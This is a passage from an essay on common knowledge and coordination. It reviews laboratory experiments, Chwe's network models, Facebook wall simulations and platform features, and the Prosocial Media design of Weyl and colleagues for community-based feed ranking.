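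The players' choices were less foolish than their losses suggest. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has a colleague who arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. Nearly everybody went to the canteen at 8:30 and about half did at 8:50, so the colleague would be in the canteen roughly 70% of the time. Going to the office alone costs as much as going to the canteen alone, so the canteen was the better choice at 8:40. A player who switched to the office alone would have lost money, and the pair had no way to arrange to switch together.

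### Advice on a screen and advice read aloud

A public announcement doesn't always work best. *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports an experiment in which 90 students in Rome played a game in pairs. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 7 and earns 6 plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the amount by which their own number exceeds it. If both choose 7, each earns 13. Choosing 1 guarantees 7, while choosing 7 against a partner who chooses 1 earns only 1.

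The students played 13 rounds and changed partners at random. After the third round, the experimenters advised some of them to choose 7 and pointed out that both players would then earn the maximum. The table gives the results for the last ten rounds.

| Treatment | How the advice arrived | Students | Pairings in which both chose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | No advice | 16 | 13.8% |
| **Order 1** | On each student's screen, every round | 30 | 27.3% |
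| **Order 2** | On the screen, every round; each student also sent it to their partner and got a confirmation | 26 | 52% |
| **Common knowledge** | The experimenter read it aloud once | 18 | 28.8% |

Advice shown on separate screens worked about as well as advice read aloud, and order 2 worked better than either. This may be partly because the screens repeated the advice every round. But in the first round after the advice, 80% of the order-2 group already chose 7, compared with 60% of those who heard it read aloud.

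Devetag and colleagues think that sending the advice felt like making a promise, so a student who had told a partner to choose 7 would feel bound to choose it too. To test this, they ran the order-2 treatment again with new students and reworded it so that each student only clicked to make the experimenter's suggestion appear on the partner's screen. The advantage over reading aloud disappeared.

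The order-1 students probably also took the suggestion on their own screen as a sign that everybody had it, although the experimenters had not told them so. They expected the average choice in the next round to be 5.5, while students without advice expected 4.6. Their guess was correct, and it was reasonable in a laboratory where everyone sits at the same kind of computer.

The experiment also differs from the market game in what people learned. The students all had the same table of payoffs and had heard the experimenter read the rules aloud, so a public announcement of the advice gave them no new information about what they could earn. In the market game, people learned from the loudspeaker that cooperation was worthwhile and that their partner knew it.

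I would not put much weight on the exact ranking either.

 The common-knowledge figure comes from only 18 students, and the significance tests treat each round as fresh evidence although the same people were playing.

Earlier experiments with advice, which Devetag and colleagues review, also had conflicting results. In one, players received advice from previous players, and groups reached the best outcome only when the experimenter read it aloud. When all the players got the same advice on paper and knew that the others had it, they ended up with the worst outcome. In another, where partners changed every round, neither reading a recommendation aloud nor handing it out was enough, and only a publicly announced bonus worked.

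### Attacking a currency

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) ran an experiment based on Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks. They found only small differences in behaviour between people given public information and people given private information. Some economists had feared that public information would make attacks less predictable, because it allows several equilibria in such models.

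The working paper *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) describes 25 sessions of 15 players each, with 345 students in all. Each player chose between a safe payment, which was either 20 or 50, and a risky option that paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option. When Y was 60, for example, at least five of the 15 had to choose it in most sessions. In 13 sessions, everybody saw Y. In the other 12, each player saw only a private number within 10 of Y.

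Players in both kinds of session settled on a threshold and took the risk whenever the number was above it. The public sessions were no harder to predict than the private ones, but players with public information quickly agreed on a threshold, attacked more successfully and earned more. They took the risk more often than the theory of private estimates predicts, but less often than would have been best for the group. The paper also describes an experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter that found no significant difference between public and private information.

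These results are compatible with the large effect in the market game, because "private" meant different things in the two settings. A baker with a private message did not know whether the butcher knew anything. A player with a private number knew that the other 14 had numbers too, all close to the truth. Players also made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds, and after each round they learned how many people had taken the risk. Someone in that position can predict the others fairly well without common knowledge of Y. With the label, a user who can't tell whether a friend saw anything is in a position closer to the baker's.

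### Public or merely prominent?

A loudspeaker makes news common knowledge, but it is also hard to miss and may sound like a hint from the experimenter about what to do. A fairer comparison would play an equally loud announcement to each player in a separate room, and vary only whether they learned that the other had heard it. The singing experiment comes close to this, because both groups faced the same screen.

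The stories and cartoons avoid the problem of loudness, but the two studies had only 60 and 57 participants, who had nothing to gain or lose. The 2026 paper's statistics suggest a real but loose pattern. In the first study, an ideal reasoner's answers uniquely accounted for 12.6% of the variation between individual ratings. The market game did pay people according to their choices, but its prices and hot dogs were imaginary.

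The effect of publicness is even harder to isolate in politics. Pinker argues that Joe Biden's poor performance in the 2024 presidential debate mattered mainly because everybody knew that everybody else was watching. His reason is that polls suggest most voters already doubted Biden's fitness. But the debate also gave party officials and donors vivid new evidence, and they might have acted on it even if each had watched a recording in private.

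### What advertisers pay for a shared audience

Chwe looked for the effect in television advertising. Some products, such as a new technology standard or an internet marketplace (examples from De Freitas and colleagues), are worth more to a buyer if other people buy them too. If publicness helps buyers coordinate, the makers of such products should pay extra to advertise on popular programmes, where each viewer knows that many others are watching. Chwe found that they do pay more per viewer.

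*Why Super Bowl ads might not be such a bad deal* (Nyhan, 2005) defends commercials during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, with Chwe's argument that other slots can't give viewers the knowledge that everyone else has seen the same commercial. Nyhan was replying to the journalist Tim Noah, who had called Super Bowl commercials a waste of money because the cost per thousand viewers had tripled since 1970, rising much faster than for ordinary network programmes. Noah calculated that a company could reach up to 60% more adults aged 18 to 49 by buying a combination of other slots.

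Advertisers have other reasons to pay more for a large audience. It may include people who watch little else, and viewers may watch the commercials in a famous broadcast more closely. Neither reason explains why makers of social products in particular would pay the premium. But social products may also be the ones that young people buy, and advertisers pay more to reach young viewers whatever they are selling. Prices alone can't fully separate these explanations, because companies choose where to advertise rather than being assigned to programmes at random.

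Advertising might also coordinate buyers without being public. *Advertising and Coordination in Markets with Consumption Scale Effects* models consumers who can't observe how much a company advertises. A consumer who sees no advertisement for a product concludes that it is probably not worth much, so companies advertise to avoid that impression. Buyers only need to treat what they have seen as a clue to what others have seen, just as Ann can treat the label on her own screen as evidence that the platform is pushing the post to Bob. This could explain why companies advertise familiar products so heavily, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would pay more per viewer for the Super Bowl than for a scattered audience that is 60% larger.

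## Which platform features come closer to common knowledge?

Some platform features, such as group chats and lists of who is going to an event, fall between a Super Bowl broadcast and a personalised feed. How much they help create common knowledge depends on who can see what about whom, which Michael Chwe studied in his work on networks.

### Who needs a link to whom

Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, models a group in which each person either revolts or stays at home. Each has a threshold, the smallest number of people, counting themselves, who must revolt for them to want to join. In a group of four, someone with threshold 1 would revolt alone, and someone with threshold 5 would never revolt. People know their own threshold and the thresholds of those who talk to them, and they know which of those people talk to one another. They revolt only if they are certain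 that enough others will. If several outcomes are possible, Chwe assumes the one with the most participation occurs.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all have threshold 2. Ann and Bob each talk to Carol, but nobody talks to them. Carol knows all three are willing, but Ann and Bob know nothing about anyone else. They stay at home, so Carol does too. If Ann and Bob also talk to each other, they can rely on each other, and all three revolt.

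Now Dan joins them, and everyone's threshold is 3. Ann talks with Bob, Bob with Carol, Carol with Dan, and Dan with Ann, so the links form a square. Ann knows that she, Bob and Dan are willing, which would be enough. But she doesn't know Carol's threshold. If it were 5, Bob would know of only one willing person besides himself and would stay at home. Ann can't rule this out, so she can't rely on Bob or, for the same reason, Dan. Everyone in the square has the same problem, so nobody revolts.

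Four links can do better if Ann, Bob and Carol all talk with one another and Dan talks only with Carol, a shape Chwe calls a kite. Ann, Bob and Carol then have common knowledge that all three are willing, so they revolt. Dan knows only Carol's threshold, so he stays at home.

A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Chwe (1996) concluded that cliques provide enough common knowledge for collective action and are in some sense necessary for it. But a movement doesn't have to be a single clique. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), Chwe looked for networks that lead everyone to act, with no unnecessary links. He found that they sort people into stages, from "initial adopters" to "late adopters". Some links inform each stage about the earlier ones, and others create common knowledge within a stage.

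### One wall in place of many links

A clique of 100 people needs 4,950 links. *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) shows that people can reach common knowledge with far fewer links if they write on one another's Facebook walls. A wall is a page where a user's friends can post messages that the user's other friends can read. In the model, everyone posts their threshold on their friends' walls, so people learn the thresholds of their friends and of their friends' friends.

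Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve each have threshold 4 and their friendships form a pentagon, in that order. Ann learns Bob's and Eve's thresholds directly, Carol's from Bob's wall and Dan's from Eve's wall. She therefore knows that all five are willing, as does everybody else. But Ann can't see whether Carol and Dan are friends. If they weren't, Carol would know only that she, Bob and Ann were willing, which is one too few, so she would stay at home, and so would Dan. That would leave only three people, so Ann can't count on a revolt, and nobody acts. The five have mutual knowledge of order 1 but not of order 2, just like Ann and Bob when both have seen the label "Fred liked this".

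Korkmaz and colleagues compare this with a larger kite that also has five people and five links, and in which everyone revolts. In such a network, Ann, Bob and Carol are all friends with one another, Bob is also friends with Dan, and Carol is also friends with Eve. Ann, Bob and Carol know everybody's threshold, but Dan and Eve have no friend in common and don't know each other's.

Ann, Carol and Dan post on Bob's wall and can see one another's posts there. They and Bob therefore have common knowledge that all four are willing, so they act. Carol, Ann, Bob and Eve get common knowledge from Carol's wall in the same way, and they act too. Dan never learns Eve's threshold, so the willingness of all five isn't even mutual knowledge of order 1. People in the kite know less than people in the pentagon, but more about what the others know.

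Korkmaz and colleagues prove that a group has common knowledge of its members' thresholds if you can divide it into two sides so that everyone on one side is friends with everyone on the other (a complete bipartite graph). Two people on opposite sides are then friends, and two people on the same side read the same walls. One side can be a single person, as when a group gathers on Bob's wall, so a group of 100 needs only 99 friendships.

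The pentagon can't meet this condition. Dividing its five people into groups of one and four would require somebody with four friends, but everyone has two. Dividing them into groups of two and three would require six links, but there are only five. Chwe's square does meet the condition, with Ann and Carol on one side and Bob and Dan on the other. If its four members posted on walls instead of just talking to their neighbours, they would all revolt.

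People in the model can also draw conclusions from what others do. Suppose the most popular person has ten friends and everybody's threshold is 11. That person and the ten friends are eleven people who share a wall, so they act together. A friend of one of them sees somebody with threshold 11 acting, infers that at least eleven people are acting, and joins in. Eventually everyone in a connected network joins. If people instead waited until they had seen eleven neighbours act, nobody could join, because nobody has eleven neighbours.

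Korkmaz and colleagues simulated the model on a network of 43,953 Facebook users, who averaged about eight friends each. Everyone's threshold was 9. When everyone was online all the time, about 80% acted at the first step, although nobody had been acting before. In a standard contagion model, where people join after enough of their neighbours have joined, hardly anyone else joined after the researchers made 30% of people act at the outset.

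When people were often offline, far fewer of them acted. If each person was online 5% of the time, 28% of people had acted after 20 steps, compared with 60% in Chwe's model, where news travels one link further at each step. If each person was online 1% of the time, nobody acted within 30 steps.

In *Effect of Interaction Mechanisms on Facebook Dynamics Using a Common Knowledge Model*, Kuhlman, Korkmaz and colleagues later simulated how movements spread on five networks, including Enron's emails and votes among Wikipedia users. Movements grew larger when people's average number of links was above the participation threshold than when it was below. Common knowledge drove the spread most where people had many links. Where they had few, the spread depended more on their ability to infer the number of participants from one participant's threshold.

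These simulations probably overstate what a real wall can do. They leave out people who are offline, and the people who are online act as if they knew exactly who else was online. On a real wall, Ann sees that Bob is a friend of Grace's, but she doesn't know whether he has looked at Grace's wall today.

### What users can see about one another

Korkmaz's walls create common knowledge because everyone reads them and knows who else does. Real platform features only partly meet this condition. Their details differ between apps, so the table sorts them by what Ann can see about Bob.

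| Feature | What Ann can see about Bob | Order of mutual knowledge | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group chat or shared wall** | That he is a member and, in some chats, that he has read the message | 1 if both have read it, 2 if each sees that the other has | Neither knows whether the other has checked who read it |
| **Live broadcast with a viewer count** | Only how many people are watching | 1 if both are watching | She can't tell whether he is one of the viewers |
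| **Event page with names** | Whether he has said he is going | 2 if each has seen the other's name | Neither knows whether the other has looked again, and people who say they are going may not go |
| **Trending list** | Nothing | 1 if both have looked | He may not have looked, or may have a different list |
| **"Marked safe"** | Whether he has said he is safe | 1 once she has seen it | He doesn't know whether she has seen it |

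A group chat avoids the label's worst problem because software doesn't choose which members get a message. Every member can also see who the others are. As with a single text, Ann and Bob can act on a message without read receipts if each is confident enough that the other reads the chat in time. Receipts help only if the right people see them. If only Grace can see who has read her message, she knows that Ann and Bob have both read it, but Ann still doesn't know whether Bob has.

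Viewers of a live broadcast all see the same thing at nearly the same moment. If each also sees that 5,000 people are watching, they come close to common knowledge, but they know each other only as unnamed viewers, like "Peggy's friends". That could be enough for a boycott that needs thousands of strangers. It doesn't help Ann decide whether to meet Bob unless he posts a comment and she sees it, and even then he may not know that she is watching.

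A study in Mexico suggests that whether a broadcast is shared can matter more than its content. As Chwe reports in his 2015 article, Eric Arias measured the effects of an audio soap opera against violence towards women in a rural community in Oaxaca. People who listened to it alone at home on a CD player did not significantly change their attitudes. It had an effect when the village loudspeaker played it or people heard it at community meetings. Chwe attributes this to each listener knowing that others had heard it. People at a meeting may also have talked about it, which could have changed their minds in other ways.

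An event page has an advantage over the label because "going" is much clearer than a like. If four in five people who click "going" turn up whatever the others do, then once Ann sees Bob's name, going is worth 3.2 to her in the meeting game and staying at home is worth 3. But Bob may have clicked only because he expected his friends to come. Chwe's villagers and revolutionaries would want to know his threshold, which an ordinary event page doesn't show.

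A trending list shows Ann that many strangers are paying attention to a topic, and so know about it, but not whether they approve of it. If everyone in the country has the same list and knows this, she can expect those strangers to have seen it too. If the platform personalises the list, she can't expect this, just as she can't expect others to have seen the same "Fred liked this" label.

Facebook's "marked safe" feature, which lets people near a disaster tell their friends they are all right, differs from the others because friends notice when someone doesn't use it. Suppose one person in a hundred has been hurt, none of the hurt people mark themselves safe, and nine in ten of the others do. If Bob hasn't marked himself safe, the chance that he is hurt rises from 1% to about 9%. That is enough for Ann to phone him, though he most likely just hasn't opened the app. If only three in ten of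 the unhurt people used the feature, the chance would rise to just 1.4%. Bob can also expect worried friends to look for his name, so he can be more confident that Ann has seen his notice than Fred can be that she has seen his like.

Bluesky, a platform similar to X, has a newer feature called starter packs, which are lists of 8 to 150 accounts that people can follow all at once. The accounts are often grouped by profession, place or interest. A pack's creator chooses its members, and Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground* that members can't add or remove themselves and may not know they are on the list. Ann can find Bob in a pack of London cyclists and guess what he knows about London and cycling, while Bob doesn't know he is in the pack.

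Kumar and colleagues compared the vocabulary of 191,648 pairs of users. Two people who shared one starter pack had vocabularies about twice as similar as those of two equally well-connected strangers, and the similarity grew with the number of packs they shared. The number of different subjects those packs covered mattered most. The researchers treat shared vocabulary as a measure of common ground, the background that people take for granted when they talk. Shared starter packs seem to be a good guide to which people know the same things. But two people can use the same words without either knowing that the other does, so the study is better evidence of mutual knowledge than of common knowledge.

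### Do platforms create common knowledge or prevent it?

Chwe wrote in 2015 that Facebook and Twitter were "prime common knowledge generators". He and his co-authors had surveyed 876 of the roughly half a million people who marched for immigrants' rights in Los Angeles on 1 May 2006. Only 19% had heard about the march through the internet. Twitter launched and Facebook opened to the public that year. Chwe argued that the two platforms made it much easier for someone thinking of joining a march to know that others knew about it.

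The survey describes how people heard about a march before either platform was widely used, so it can't show what the platforms changed. Knowing that others know is also only second-order knowledge, which falls short of common knowledge. Chwe's claim is more convincing for walls, groups and event pages than for feeds that differ from person to person.

Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *Prosocial Media*, a proposal also listed as *Community by Design*. Platforms choose posts for people by guessing which communities they belong to, but don't show them who else in those communities sees and accepts the same posts. Someone may conclude that a viral post reflects what nearly everyone thinks when it has circulated only in a narrow group. On this account, people do form beliefs about what others know and think, but those beliefs are often wrong.

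Chwe and Weyl's team largely describe different features. Bob's wall shows the same posts to all his friends, and they can see who wrote there. A personalised feed may show Ann and Bob the same post, but neither can tell that the other was shown it.

*An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, July 2026) supports the pessimists, though less strongly than it first appears to. It simulates 500 people who talk in pairs. One person passes on an item, such as a slang term, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the reply gets lost, the sender has to decide what the silence means. Over time, each person becomes more certain or less certain that others know each item.

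In the "offline" simulations, one reply in ten gets lost and senders take silence as rejection. In the "online" simulations, half the replies get lost and senders take silence as neither acceptance nor rejection. With 16 competing items, the online simulations ended with about 12 separate groups on average, each with its own idea of what others knew, while the offline ones ended with about two. With eight items or fewer, the offline simulations typically ended with a single group.

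Missing online replies were only part of the cause, because their effect depended on how senders interpreted silence. Ye and colleagues also varied the loss of replies and the meaning of silence separately. When senders took silence as rejection, losing more replies made a single group more likely, because people quickly dropped most items and settled on the same few. When senders took silence as acceptance and there were at least eight items, the population often had no common ground.

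The contrast between online and offline therefore depends on the assumption that people online read little into silence. Ye and colleagues chose this assumption because it seemed plausible, and did not measure it. People clearly do read into silence when, for example, somebody hasn't marked themselves safe. The simulation also leaves out broadcasts, feeds and people with huge followings. Finally, the researchers count people as sharing common ground if their ideas about what others know are similar, without checking whether those people know that their ideas are similar.

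### "Americans agree on"

Weyl and colleagues propose a design that would show people what their communities have in common. The platform first identifies communities from people's memberships, contacts and reactions to posts. It then looks for posts that members accept across their usual divisions, and for posts that represent one side of a dispute. Somebody in the United States might see the first kind marked "Americans agree on" and the second marked "Americans are debating", with a link to the other side's arguments. Because people belong to several communities, one post could have several marks, for example if Republicans agree on something that Americans as a whole are debating.

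The platform also ranks posts by community. A post scores high in a community if it interests the members and either unites them or clearly represents one side. To calculate the post's share of Ann's attention, the platform multiplies three numbers for each of her communities: the post's score there, her devotion to the community, and the community's weight in the system. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for all posts. The formula also has a term, left out here, that scores the post for Ann personally.

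For example, suppose Ann and Bob are both Americans and chess players. One post scores 1 among Americans and 0 among chess players, another scores the reverse, and no other posts compete for attention. Ann's devotion is 0.8 to Americans and 0.2 to chess players, and Bob's is the reverse.

| Weight of the American community | Share of Ann's attention for the American post | Share of Bob's |
|---|---|---|
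| **1** | 80% | 20% |
| **4** | 94% | 50% |

With equal weights, the post dominates Ann's feed, but Bob may well miss it. If the American community has four times the weight of the chess players, Bob is much more likely to see it. Weyl and colleagues say that equally devoted members would see a post with similar prominence, and they give this as a key reason to keep the formula explicit. Ann could then tell from her own feed roughly what other devoted members were seeing.

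The ranking matters more than the wording because it determines whether the wording is true. If "Americans agree on" appears on Ann's screen but the platform rarely shows the post to Bob, the mark has the same defect as "Fred liked this". It is also more misleading, because it gives Ann a reason to expect that Bob has seen the post, so she may turn up alone. If everyone gets the post without a mark, they all know its content, but each may suppose that the platform picked it just for them. That is still only mutual knowledge of order 1, but it misleads nobody. People who keep hearing others mention the same posts may also work out that everyone gets them.

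Even the full design would not create common knowledge in the strict sense, a standard Weyl and colleagues call "absurdly stringent". They aim for common p-belief instead. Some people would still miss notices or see them at different times, so the design would suit a slow change of attitude better than coordinating a meeting at seven o'clock.

Platforms have tried parts of the idea. Polis, an online tool for public consultation, looks for statements supported across opposing groups, and people in Taiwan have used it in debates on technology regulation and marriage equality. X's Community Notes, which add context to posts, use a formula designed to discount raters' political leanings. These systems identify agreement within a single audience or conversation, but they don't rank a feed so that members of many overlapping communities can expect one another to see the same things.

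Weyl and colleagues describe their full system as "speculative and untested". They don't know whether software can identify communities accurately enough, whether communities would pay for the service, or whether users would bother with the controls. They suggest that a political platform could begin by testing the marks and the ranking on some users and measuring whether people become better at judging what others think. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether people who see the marks are better at acting together. To find that out, researchers would have to give people something like the meeting game and compare marked posts with equally prominent unmarked ones.

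### The price of being seen

A mark that helps people act together can also make it harder for them to disagree. Someone who sees "Americans agree on" above a view they reject knows that their neighbours may have seen it too, and may decide to keep quiet. If they also stop reacting honestly to posts, the software will overestimate agreement, which will help keep the mark in place. This effect may be small for likes, since X's users didn't clearly give risky posts more likes after the platform hid likers' names. It could be larger for comments, which everyone can read.

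Most of the features in the table also reduce people's privacy. Bob can't claim that he missed a message if the chat shows that he read it. The marks in Weyl's design require the platform to work out which communities people belong to, possibly including their religion or ethnicity. Weyl and colleagues suggest that the platform could publish only totals for each community, not individual reactions. People could also hide some of their memberships. That would protect Ann's privacy from other users but not from the platform.

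Whoever controls the mark would have considerable power. The platform would decide which communities exist and who may speak for them. Weyl and colleagues think the government's communications office would often be the natural representative for a city or a country. Representatives could pay for more weight, as in the second row of the table above, and sell advertisers some of the standing that gives new posts their first audience. Members could vote to replace a representative, but the required margin would be high enough to discourage votes over passing complaints.

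A government could use such a system to make true news public, or to make people believe that everyone else supports the government. Lewis's account allows for common knowledge of something false, so a false mark could lead people to act together just as well as a true one, at least until they told each other what they actually knew. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, citing evidence that the Nazi party gained power fastest in the parts of Germany with the strongest social ties.

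Some groups can act together without making anything public beforehand. In 2015, Chwe described Callisto, a reporting system that a nonprofit was developing for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor could upload evidence, and the system would forward it to the authorities only if somebody else uploaded evidence about the same person. Survivors could therefore avoid being the only accuser without knowing in advance that there was another victim.

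The same method could work for Ann and Bob. Each could privately tell a website, "I'll go if the other does", and the site would notify them only after both had promised. Each would promise without knowing whether the other had, and neither would have anything to explain if the other never signed up. They would still have to trust the site and read the notice, and Ann could not be certain that Bob had read his.
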